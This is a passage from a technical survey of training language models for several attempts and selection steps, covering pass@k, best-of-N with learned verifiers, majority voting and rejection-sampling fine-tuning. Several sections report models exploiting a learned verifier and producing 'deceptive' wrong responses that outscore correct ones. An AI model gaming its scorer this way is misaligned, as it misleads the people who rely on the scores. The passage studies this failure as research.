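Another possibility is to keep sampling until an attempt succeeds and to minimize the expected number of attempts. A policy that gives the right answer with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. In the date example, if the policy answers A with probability x, the expected number is 0.6/x + 0.4/(1 − x). Kumar, Sunny and colleagues (2020), in *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?*, give the general solution as part of a wider theory of guessing. Each answer's probability should be proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here, that gives x = 0.55 and an average of 1.98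 attempts. If the model always chose A, sampling would never end for 40% of users.

The table compares the best probabilities under each objective.

| What counts | Answers right with chances 0.6 and 0.4 | Answers right with chances 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| pass@2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| pass@4 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.38, 0.11 |
| log p | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
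| Expected number of attempts | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 |

In the two-answer case, the same probabilities maximize expected pass@2 and expected log p only because a sample that isn't one answer must be the other. With three answers, the best probabilities differ because two attempts are too few for pass@2 to benefit from putting any probability on a very unlikely answer.

### Uncertainty that the training data hide

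The square-root rule also appears in work on why reinforcement learning often fails on new problems. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) trained a system to assign one of ten labels to small pictures of clothing. The system lost a point for each wrong guess and tried again on the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses.

The correct label is known for the training pictures, so the best policy names it immediately. Standard reinforcement learning produced a policy that always gave the same label for a given picture. On a new picture, it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake until time ran out. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with one policy that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that tried labels in order of likelihood without repeating any. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard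 policy did worst on new ones.

Ghosh and colleagues explain this as hidden uncertainty. Many labeling rules fit the training pictures but disagree about new ones, and the system has no way to identify the correct rule. Labeling a new picture is like playing a game in which one of those rules is picked at random at the start and kept hidden. They call this game an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" refers to missing knowledge and a POMDP is a decision problem with facts that the agent cannot observe. A policy that always gives the same answer is high-risk in this game because if that answer is wrong, every guess fails.

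The best strategy depends on whether the system keeps a record of its earlier guesses. If it does, it should try the labels in order, from most to least likely. If it doesn't, it should sample each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being correct. In the date example, the first strategy takes 1.4 attempts on average and the second takes 1.98. Independent attempts resemble the case without a record, so only randomness can keep them from all failing in the same way, but it also wastes some attempts on repeated answers. With x = 0.6, two independent attempts give the same answer 52% of the time.

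This matters for language models because developers train them on problems with known answers, often the same ones many times. Early in training, the model cannot yet tell many of these problems apart, so pass@k rewards a useful spread. If the model later learns each training problem individually, p reaches 1 on all of them, and the objective no longer rewards keeping alternatives. Pass@k training can then lose the spread that would have helped on new problems that are still ambiguous to the model, much as it did with the clothing labeler. The clothing experiment cannot show how often this happens in language models.

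A model can also sensibly respond to hidden uncertainty by choosing one approach that works across the possible cases. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, which worked perfectly in every training zoo, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time anywhere. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it should look through the windows, although this was never the best choice in training. Similarly, a date-reading program that detects the format from the rest of the file could pass both sets of tests. If the model can reliably write such a program, it should always do so instead of alternating between A and B.

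### Graded rewards and riskier attempts

When rewards are graded, training for several attempts can also make each attempt riskier. Walder and Karkhanis illustrate this with a policy that draws a number from a normal distribution with a trainable mean and a fixed standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is the square of the number if it lies between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the best draw is as close to 1 as possible without exceeding it.

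With one attempt, the best mean is about 0.86. About 8% of draws exceed 1 and get no reward, and the average reward is 0.66. With eight attempts, the best mean rises to about 0.97. At that mean, 38% of draws exceed 1 and the average reward falls to 0.52, but the expected best of eight rises from 0.91 to 0.94. The extra failures do little harm because at least one of the eight attempts almost always stays below 1.

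The result depends on the policy's limited precision. If training could also shrink the standard deviation, the best policy for any number of attempts would aim exactly at 1 and never miss. So the example is relevant to tasks where a model cannot fully control the quality of its output, such as writing a very fast program that might contain a bug.

The maximum also doesn't show how bad the failures are. Suppose an attempt that exceeds 1 loses ten points instead of earning zero. The best mean then drops from 0.86 to about 0.74 with one attempt, but only from 0.97 to about 0.95 with eight. The drop is smaller with eight because the penalty affects the result only when all eight exceed 1.

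Whether a policy should take the same risk on every attempt depends on whether the attempts succeed or fail together. Nishimori and colleagues analyze a choice between a safe option that always gives a reward of 2 and a risky option that can give more but averages only 1. Suppose the risky option gives 10 with probability 0.1 and its outcome is the same on every attempt, like a proof strategy that either suits the problem or does not. A policy with two attempts then maximizes its expected best reward by choosing the risky option 31% of the time. This raises the expected best reward from 2 to about 2.25 and lowers the average reward per attempt from 2 to 1.69. Always choosing the risky option would give an expected best reward of only 1, however many attempts the policy had.

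If attempts succeed or fail independently, as when a long calculation can go wrong at any step, repeating a risky approach works well. Eight risky attempts then have an expected best reward of 5.7, compared with 2 from always choosing the safe option. A model can therefore achieve high max@k by using the same risky approach in every attempt.

This kind of risk-taking doesn't help when rewards are 0 or 1 and the answer is known, because only an attempt's chance of success matters. It becomes attractive when a rare high score is worth many low ones, but it is safe only if failed attempts do no harm. A bad draft that nobody uses does little harm, but an agent that deletes the wrong file during one of eight attempts has done damage even if another attempt gets a perfect score. Max@k doesn't count that damage, so a developer who trains an agent with it has to penalize damage separately for every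 attempt.

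## How does training change when a fallible scorer or a vote picks the answer?

A learned verifier or a vote can pick a wrong answer even when one of the attempts is correct, so the best policy depends on the selection method.

Suppose 30% of a model's responses to a problem are correct and 68% are plainly wrong, and the verifier scores the plainly wrong ones low. The other 2% are deceptive, meaning they are wrong but score higher than any correct response. Best-of-N succeeds if at least one sample is correct and none is deceptive, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N.

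| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@N | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| best-of-N | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The deceptive responses hardly matter for a single attempt, but with 100 samples one of them is nearly always picked. At N = 8, turning a few deceptive responses into correct ones helps about 13 times as much as turning the same number of plainly wrong responses into correct ones. Turning deceptive responses into plainly wrong ones also helps, but training for pass@1 or pass@8 would not reward that change, because neither kind is correct.

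### Training through the selection step

Chow and colleagues maximize the expected true reward of the response that the verifier picks, which complicates the gradient. For a single sample, the effect of a parameter change on the output's log-probability is easy to compute. For best-of-N, this effect also depends on how the output ranks against everything else the policy might produce. Picking the highest score also has no useful derivative, because the choice switches abruptly from one response to another.

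Chow and colleagues get round this with a smooth approximation. Let w be a response's win rate, the probability that it scores at least as high as a fresh sample from the policy. The probability that best-of-N returns the response is then roughly proportional to

(its probability under the policy) × exp(λw)

where λ is a constant that grows with N. For N = 4 and no tied scores, best-of-N returns a response of median score exactly half as often as the policy produces it, and the approximation gives 0.42 times as often. For the top response, the exact factor is 4 and the approximate one is 5.0.

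The supervised version maximizes the probability that best-of-N returns an expert's answer. Each update makes the expert answer more likely and the model's current pick less likely. It also changes the probabilities of other responses, because they affect the win rate. If the current pick scores higher than the expert answer, responses with scores between the two become less likely, because best-of-N would select them over the expert answer.

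In the reinforcement version, the verifier's pick gets credit equal to its true reward minus the average true reward of such picks. If the pick is correct, the update also lowers the probability of responses that would have outscored it, which is how the method can learn to avoid deceptive responses.

The approximation is convenient but not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues' rule credits each sample with the difference it makes to the group's result. It works for any function of the group, although they do not apply it to learned verifiers. Here it would give the verifier's pick its own true reward minus the runner-up's, and every other sample zero. A deceptive response picked over a correct runner-up would therefore get −1.

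### Separate weights for right and wrong samples

When the verifier is exact and rewards are 0 or 1, the objective reduces to pass@N and no approximation is needed. Chow and colleagues derive an update with separate weights for correct and wrong picks. If q is the probability that one attempt fails, the weights are

correct: N q^(N−1) / (1 − q^N)  wrong: N q / (1 − q)

They describe the method as pushing probability away from wrong responses, and their pseudocode subtracts the wrong-sample term, but their derivation adds it. Averaging over the responses that best-of-N returns shows that adding is correct. For N = 4 and a failure rate of q = 0.9, adding the term multiplies the pass@1 gradient by 2.9, as the pass@4 formula requires, while subtracting it multiplies the gradient by 55. Subtracting still gives the right gradient direction on any one prompt, but the gradient is too large by a factor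 of (1 + q)/(1 − q), so training favors hard prompts far more than it would under pass@N.

A variant that learns only from correct picks avoids the problem. It multiplies the correct-sample weight by (1 − q), and the resulting weight always lies between 0 and 1. This variant also follows the pass@N gradient.

In an independent test, the two-weight method worked on small graphs but failed on larger ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, wrote their own implementation because they found no official code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find paths through star-shaped graphs. The method worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success. It failed on graphs with five branches of five nodes, although ordinary reinforcement learning worked there. Under the two-weight method,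 the model's responses degenerated into repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, but the model still produced no correct answers.

Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the failure to very large updates from wrong samples when q is close to 1. This is plausible, since with N = 32 and q = 0.99 the formulas give a weight of about 85 for a correct sample and 3,168 for a wrong one. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model never found a path, and neither this method nor any alternative they tried could learn. Mixing in five-branch graphs solved the task without any change to the algorithm.

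### What the first experiments found

Chow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They trained it on 12,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and tested it on 500 others. The verifier was a separate Gemma 2B model trained to predict whether a response was correct, using solutions written by a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Training with this verifier and N = 32 raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%, solving 20 more problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score did poorly, probably because the model learned to exploit the verifier. Using the same verifier in training and testing also mattered. Versions that used the true reward to pick the answer during training improved on the original model, but by substantially less.

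The verifier-trained model also improved on single attempts, from 22% to 26%. Drawing 32 samples and selecting one therefore added about 5 points both before and after training. Training made the model better at solving the problems, but there is little sign that it increased the gain from selection.

The methods ranked differently on pass@32. Training with the true reward as the verifier raised it from 60.0% to 67.0%, while training with the learned verifier brought no significant gain. A model can learn which of its responses a particular verifier overrates and still solve few additional problems. The gain also depended on drawing many samples in training. With 16 per prompt instead of 32, the reinforcement methods reached only 58% to 60%, no better than the original model.

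In the coding experiments, the model was trained on a set of short Python problems and tested on the 164 problems in HumanEval. The variant that learns only from correct samples raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1% (nine more problems solved), while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8% (three fewer).

These models are small and the differences are modest. Bagirov and colleagues later adapted the method to graded rewards and reused samples, raising max@k by up to 3.7 points over earlier methods. Other researchers also train the part that picks the answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a single model learns to write candidate solutions under a pass@k objective and to combine them into one answer under a pass@1 objective. *Advancing the Pareto Frontier of Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Path Plan Aggregation* (2025) alternates between updating a planner and the aggregator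 that judges its plans. The updates are short because each part's training signal depends on the other, so a large change in one could disrupt the other.

### The claim of a "meta-strategy"

Chow and colleagues say their models learn a "meta-strategy" of mixing their best responses with more diverse ones. Their evidence is the best-of-N and pass@N scores and an argument about the weights in the binary version. In that argument, lowering the probability of wrong responses shifts probability toward responses that were already likely. If those later fail, further updates shift it again, so the model keeps exploring. And a model that can already produce a correct solution does not need to use all N samples on it.

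The appendix adds scores for a 9-billion-parameter model, other benchmarks, different numbers of training samples and a change of verifier at test time. It does not count distinct answers or solution methods, or compare samples drawn for the same problem.

The scores could arise without a mixed strategy, because pass@32 also rises if the model solves hard problems slightly more often, even if every correct solution is the same. The argument about the weights also depends on subtracting the wrong-sample term, but the derivation adds it. The claim is therefore a hypothesis about the models that the experiments did not test directly.

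### When more exploration makes selection worse

Before any fine-tuning, Chow and colleagues measured how Gemma 2B responded to more samples and higher temperatures. Pass@N always rose with N, and so did the best temperature for it. Best-of-N accuracy with a learned verifier improved with N at very low temperatures. At higher temperatures, more samples generally lowered it, and it fell faster as the temperature increased. Sampling more randomly produced more bad responses, and the verifier sometimes ranked one of them first.

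The 9-billion-parameter policy and verifier showed the same pattern more weakly. After training with the verifier, the 2-billion-parameter model also lost less accuracy at high temperatures. The value of exploration therefore depends on the verifier as well as the problem, because spreading probability over unusual responses raises the chance of finding both a correct answer and a response the verifier overrates.

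Sriraman and Block (2026) express this trade-off as a bound in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by how often the returned response beats a random one from the same policy, and verifier error by how often the verifier misjudges a random pair of responses. Up to constants, best-of-N falls short of a better target policy by at most the sum of two terms, one that grows roughly as N times the verifier's error and one that shrinks as N grows, because more samples make it more likely that at least one response is as good as the target policy's.

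In the opening example, the verifier's error is only 2.6%, where scoring two equally wrong responses differently counts as half an error. Yet at N = 32, almost half of the returned answers are wrong. The possible gain from extra samples also grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if true rewards follow a normal distribution, even a perfect selector gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. The expected best of 32 samples is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above.

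Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal in the worst case among methods that only draw and score samples. This qualifies an earlier result by Huang and colleagues, who found best-of-N suboptimal when judged by average reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the two measures agree, and tuned best-of-N is optimal under both.

Too large an N still causes harm, so Sriraman and Block also propose returning a random response from the top fraction of scores instead of the very top one. In the opening example, choosing at random from the top quarter succeeds 92% of the time as N grows, because deceptive responses make up only 2 of those 25 percentage points. Best-of-N reaches at most 81% there. (A worst-case guarantee leaves room for another rule to do better on a particular problem.)

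*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) sorts remedies for verifier error by whether they change the score, the selection rule or the model. The top-fraction rule changes the selection rule, and the pessimistic scoring in *From Curiosity to Caution* changes the score. Chow and colleagues change the model, which takes far more resources and ties the model to a particular verifier. A developer with a fixed model could first try a smaller N or a more cautious selection rule.

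Verifier errors can also corrupt training, especially on hard problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that the more attempts a problem takes before one passes, the more likely that pass is to be false. Suppose a verifier accepts all correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, 66% are wrong. A pass@k rule gives the most credit to a lone success on a hard problem, where a pass from an imperfect verifier is most likely to be false.

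*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measured the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the verifier and retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered GRPO's average single-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.4% to 46.8%, and its pass@32 from 70.1% to 67.7%. Rejecting 10% of correct answers did at most about half as much damage. A method that also rewards variety among correct responses still outperformed GRPO, but its results fell similarly because false passes make it reward variety among wrong responses. Random noise is a mild test because a policy cannot learn to trigger it, as it can with a learned verifier's consistent mistakes.

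### Changing the reward instead

Another approach changes the reward but keeps the training algorithm the same. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) aim to train a model that beats the original when both use the same selection procedure, without drifting too far from the original. They prove that for any such procedure, ordinary reinforcement learning reaches the best policy when the reward is transformed in a suitable way. The exact transformation depends on that policy and is impractical to compute for a real model, so they approximate it.

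The method first calibrates the scores. For each prompt, it draws 100 responses from the original model, then replaces a new response's score with the fraction of those 100 that the new response beats. A raw score of 3.1 might be excellent on one prompt and ordinary on another, but a calibrated score of 0.9 always means the response scored higher than 90% of the original model's sampled responses.

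The second step stretches the top of the scale. For best-of-4, it replaces a calibrated score u with e^(10u). Moving from the median to the 90th percentile then adds about 8,000 to the reward, and moving from there to the top adds about 14,000. On the calibrated scale, the first improvement was four times as large as the second. For best-of-2, the gentler e^(5u) worked better, since a response needs to beat only one other.

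Balashankar and colleagues tested their method on Google's PaLM-2 S model, with a larger model judging the responses. Their method's best-of-4 win rate against the original model was higher than the best alternative's by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and up to 8% on summarization. The same framework can prepare a model for an attacker who makes N attempts to get a harmful response and uses the worst one. The transformation then stretches the bottom of the scale, which improved the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5%.

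InfAlign's derivation assumes that the reward used to select a response is also the true reward. Calibration made the trained models less prone to exploiting the reward model's errors, but a model cannot learn from this objective which high-scoring responses are wrong. It can with Chow and colleagues' version, which also uses the true reward. But someone must supply the true reward during training, which is hard for a task such as writing a helpful reply.

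### Picking the answer by vote

When answers are short enough to compare, a user can return the most common final answer among k samples instead of using a verifier. Tang and colleagues train for this by rewarding the group of k samples when its most common answer is correct. As with pass@k, a sample's credit is the group's reward minus the reward the group would get without that sample.

Suppose three of five attempts answer 12 and two answer 15. Removing one of the 12s leaves a tie, which is broken at random, so each 12 gets a credit of 1/2 if 12 is correct and −1/2 if 15 is correct. The 15s get no credit in either case, because removing one of them leaves 12 as the winner. If the leading answer is ahead by two or more votes, no sample gets any credit.

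This objective can favor the opposite policy from pass@k. In the earlier date example, where A is right for 60% of users and B for 40%, pass@3 peaks at 0.88 when the policy chooses A 55% of the time. With that mix, a vote among three attempts is right only 51.5% of the time, because a correct answer that appears only once is outvoted. The best policy for the vote always chooses A, which is right for 60% of users.

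Some kinds of variety do not hurt voting. Attempts can reach the same answer by different routes, and wrong answers do less harm when they are scattered. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, a large vote will almost always be right when the rest is spread thinly over many wrong answers, but almost always wrong when the other 60% goes to a single wrong answer.

The gains in Tang and colleagues' experiments were small. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for a vote among four attempts did slightly better on the training problems than one trained for average accuracy, but slightly worse on the test problems. The variant that subtracts the group's average advantage did slightly better on the test problems.

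Their method needs the correct answer during training. Some researchers train without it and reward each sample for agreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single prompt, this drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers, in which the reward reinforces whatever the model already tends to answer.

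Majority rewards can improve accuracy across many prompts even though the majority is sometimes wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites a case in which they raised the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 MATH problems. It argues that because all prompts update the same parameters, the errors from wrong majorities partly cancel while the useful part of the signal adds up. In the paper's own experiments, training with correct answers still led to higher vote accuracy on new problems, and the majority reward mainly made single attempts more reliable.

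## What does fine-tuning on selected samples teach a model?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model to imitate only those of its own responses that pass a check, whereas a majority reward trains it on its own answers without checking them. This is ordinary supervised training, which raises the probability of every token in each kept response, as if an expert had written it. The fine-tuned model can then generate the responses for another round.

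### From STaR to current practice

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of this method in *STaR*. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write a short explanation before each answer. They kept the explanations that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

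STaR took only the most likely response to each problem, so it collected at most one solution per problem in each round. Problems the model got wrong would have added no training data, so Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answers to those problems, asked for explanations that led to them, and removed the answers from the prompts before training.

*RAFT* (2023) applied the loop to graded rewards by keeping the highest-scoring of K responses to each prompt. The paper interprets this as learning repeatedly from best-of-K, so the method is a simple form of best-of-N distillation.

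Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used the loop on larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family, with right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics and code. They left out STaR's hints, which in early tests produced many solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Training on the model's own filtered solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, and it improved pass@k and majority voting as well as single attempts. Most of the gain came in the first couple of rounds. Like STaR, the method fine-tunes the original model in each round, which preserved performance on other tasks better than continuing from the latest model.

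The "EM" in their method, ReST-EM, stands for expectation-maximization, a general statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step defines a target, here the current policy restricted to correct responses and rescaled so that their probabilities add up to one. The maximization step fits the policy to that target. Each full round raises a lower bound on log p, the objective that appeared earlier as an alternative to pass@k.

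Many methods for training reasoning models build their data by sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones, as *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) notes. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for physical agents, places this step between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four attempts at each query, and another model rejects those with incoherent reasoning or shortcuts. The developers then train an earlier version of the model on the remaining attempts and start the second stage from the result. They also favor queries on which the remaining attempts agree, which makes the data more reliable but leaves out many of the queries on which the model's answers still vary.

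The filter also discards information about mistakes. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that on some problems it failed often, nearly always with the same wrong answer. On other problems it failed rarely, but in many different ways. The filter keeps only correct solutions in both cases, so the model gets no direct signal that it keeps making the same mistake.

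### What best-of-N does to two correct answers

Suppose a problem has two correct answers. The policy gives A with probability 0.15 and B with probability 0.05, so p = 0.20. An exact verifier scores both answers 1 and everything else 0, and best-of-N breaks ties at random. Its output then has these probabilities:

correct response: its original probability × (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

wrong response: its original probability × (1 − p)^(N−1)

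For N = 4, the factors are 2.95 and 0.51. A rises to 0.443 and B to 0.148, so the chance of a correct output rises from 0.20 to 0.59. If a model learns this distribution perfectly and the developer repeats the process, the chance of a correct output reaches 0.97, with A at 0.73 and B at 0.24. The two rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-16.

The ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 1 throughout training because the verifier scores them the same, so selection depends only on how often each appears. Increasing N doesn't change this. B still becomes easier to find because training shifts probability from wrong answers to both A and B. The chance that four attempts include B rises from 19% before training to 67% after two rounds.

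Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has a stricter target than best-of-N distillation. When all four samples are wrong, best-of-4 still returns one of them, but rejection sampling drops the problem for that round. The target is therefore 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and zero for everything else. Real models don't reach this target because they use the same parameters for every problem and training stops before the fit is perfect.

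### How the rarer answer can disappear

The ratio is an average over many batches, and a single batch can differ greatly from it. Of the batches of four that contain a correct answer, 69% contain no B. A model that closely fits a batch without B will produce B less often, so the next batch will be less likely to include it.

Suppose the loop keeps four correct responses to the problem in each round and the model learns to reproduce their proportions exactly. At the start, two randomly chosen correct responses differ 37.5% of the time. The expected rate falls by a quarter each round, to 28% after one round and 9% after five, although B's expected share stays at 25%. The same arithmetic describes genetic drift, in which a rare gene variant can disappear from a small population by chance. Fine-tuning the original model afresh in each round doesn't fully prevent this loss of variety, because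 the latest model still generates the new data.

Keeping only one correct response per problem is the extreme case. The training set then contains either A or B for this problem, and a model that memorizes the training set will give only that answer. The damage is smaller if A and B are general methods, such as induction and a convexity argument. Across many similar problems, the data would still contain both in a ratio of about 3 to 1, and the model could learn to use both.

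Developers who compare ways of selecting training samples need several runs of each. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested training on all correct solutions, on only the one its verifier ranked highest, and on a targeted mixture. With all correct solutions, the model solved 60.1% of the easy and medium problems in one run and 55.7% in a second run with a different random seed, a gap that could easily hide the effect of the selection method.

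Selecting by a graded score removes one of the answers more systematically. Suppose the scorer gives one correct answer a higher score than the other, perhaps because it is shorter. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a score difference of 0.001 has the same effect as a difference of 0.5. The table shows the result of two rounds of best-of-4 with perfect imitation.

| Scorer | A | B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
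| Rates A and B equally | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Prefers A | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Prefers B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

If the scorer scores A higher, A is more than 30,000 times as common as B after a third round. If it scores B higher, A nearly disappears instead. Losing one of two correct answers does no harm on this problem, but it matters if A and B are methods and only one of them works on a new problem.

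### Three ways to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N distillation needs a measure of how far the policy is from its target, the best-of-N distribution. Most methods use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to a response. The forward divergence averages over responses from the target, so it penalizes a policy that rarely gives a response the target often gives. The backward divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalizes the policy for giving responses that are rare under the target.

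Both are zero only when the policy matches the target, so a perfectly flexible model would learn the same distribution either way. The choice matters when a model cannot match the target. Suppose correct solutions have two parts, and the target uses method A for both parts 49% of the time, method B for both parts 49% of the time, and an incoherent mixture the other 2%. Suppose also that the model is too limited to make the second part depend on the first. Minimizing the forward divergence makes it choose A half the time for each part, so half its solutions are incoherent. Minimizing the backward divergence makes it use one method, say A, for both parts about 95% of the time, and it almost never uses B for both. (Real language models can coordinate the parts of a solution, but they face subtler limits of the same kind.)

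Supervised training on the best samples, as in RAFT, minimizes the forward divergence. In BOND, Sessa and colleagues use the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. On a summarization task with N = 8, weighting the two equally brought the policy close to the target by both measures. It also raised the responses' ranking about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and more than the forward divergence alone did.

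The backward part of BOND works like reinforcement learning in which the reward is essentially the logarithm of a response's percentile among the original model's responses. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69 to this reward, but moving from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.12. InfAlign's reward for best-of-4 has the opposite shape, because a later selection step discards bad responses. A distilled model gives only one response, so avoiding bad ones is more important.

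*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) minimizes only the backward divergence. Its objective adds the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the average log-probability of the policy's responses under the target, which is the best-of-N distribution. The entropy term keeps the policy from always giving the target's most likely response, but the objective never favors more spread than the target has.

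Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and compared four training methods at many settings. They counted the trained models that no other beat on both reward and closeness to the original model. Half of these came from the researchers' own method, 33% from PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm), 10% from DPO (which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses) and 7% from BoNBoN. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than all four. Supervised training on best-of-N samples did not balance reward and closeness well.

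BoNBoN is the method of Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. It combines the forward divergence with a second objective that also uses the worst response in each batch. If scores have no ties, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n times its percentile (as a fraction) to the power n − 1. From this, Gui and colleagues calculate how much the log-ratio between the best and worst response's probabilities should rise on average:

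(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8, training pushes the log-ratio toward 18.15, so the developer doesn't have to choose how strongly to separate good responses from bad ones.

Each objective has a weakness when used alone. Supervised training on the best responses improved the model only slightly. Training can improve the ratio objective by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the worse one's falls further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The supervised part of the combined method prevents this by keeping the best responses likely. On dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, BoNBoN reached high win rates against the original model with little change in response length. Versions of DPO and a related method that reached similar win rates nearly doubled the average length.

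Gui and colleagues also prove that best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for its divergence from the original model. At n = 8, it beats a response from the original model 8/9 of the time, and no policy with the same divergence can improve on that by more than about one percentage point. This result is about single responses, and it allows the spread of the model's responses to narrow considerably, since half of all best-of-8 outputs rank in the top 8% of what the original model writes.

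It is hard to say which distillation method is best, because BoNBoN did well in its own paper but poorly in the film-review comparison, which used a different model and task. All three papers mainly report rewards, win rates and divergence from the original model, none of which measures how many different responses a model gives.

Some developers repeat the distillation. BOND, for example, applies best-of-N many times with a small N, updating the reference policy along with the model. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game between two policies, each optimized to produce responses at least as good as the other's. Without a pull toward the original model, only the top-scoring responses remain. With an exact verifier, these would be A and B in their original ratio, but a graded scorer would leave only the one it scores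 higher. Mixing the original policy back in at every round can preserve more of the original spread. The paper also derives a more efficient algorithm for a closely related game, which performed as well as or better than BOND's practical version.

### Dividing by the number of correct samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also requires deciding how much weight to give each problem. If a developer puts all correct responses into one dataset, a problem the model solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. Giving every solved problem the same total weight optimizes a different objective, in which hard problems count for much more.

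The reason is easiest to see in a single update. The gradient of p is a sum over all correct responses, each contributing its probability times the gradient of its log-probability. Dividing that sum by p turns it into an average over correct responses, and it also turns the gradient of p into the gradient of log p. So the average over the correct samples in a batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of log p, provided that there are any. With n samples, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and otherwise the update is zero. On average, the update is therefore

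(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p × gradient of p

Best-of-n also multiplies the probability of a correct response by the first factor. Dividing by all n samples instead would give the gradient of p alone, which is ordinary pass@1 training.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* connects this to pass@k through the series for the logarithm:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Pass@k has the same gradient as −(1 − p)^k, so the gradient of log p is a sum of pass@k gradients, each divided by k. Stopping after n terms gives the update above. For p = 0.2 and n = 4, the four terms have weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.95.

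In code, the change to ordinary reinforcement learning takes one line. After subtracting the average reward, the new method divides by that average instead of by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. If one of four samples is correct, it gets a credit of 3 and each wrong one gets −1. If three are correct, each gets 1/3 and the wrong one still gets −1. (The practical version makes no update when every sample fails, which reduces the number of terms from n to n − 1.)

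How the developer weights correct responses can determine whether a model keeps two answers or only one. In the earlier date example, where A is right for 60% of users and B for 40%, suppose the model starts by choosing A 60% of the time and imitates its training data perfectly. If the developer keeps every correct response, A gains both because it is right for more users and because the model tries it more often. The odds in favor of A grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so after ten rounds the model chooses A 99% of the time. If the developer instead gives equal weight to each user with at least one success in n = 8 samples, the mix stays at about 60% A.

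Keeping one randomly chosen correct response per problem also gives solved problems equal weight, but it discards variety within each problem, as in the case of two correct answers. Keeping all K correct responses, each with a weight of 1/K, preserves that variety.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same connection between rejection sampling and log p. They see no reason to prefer log p to p, because a model flexible enough to solve every problem maximizes both by answering everything correctly. They add that training on log p resembles standard maximum-likelihood training only when a problem has a single correct response. When there are several, the objective does not favor any particular division of probability among them. Their argument about flexible models does not apply to the date example, where no policy can satisfy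 every user on the first attempt.

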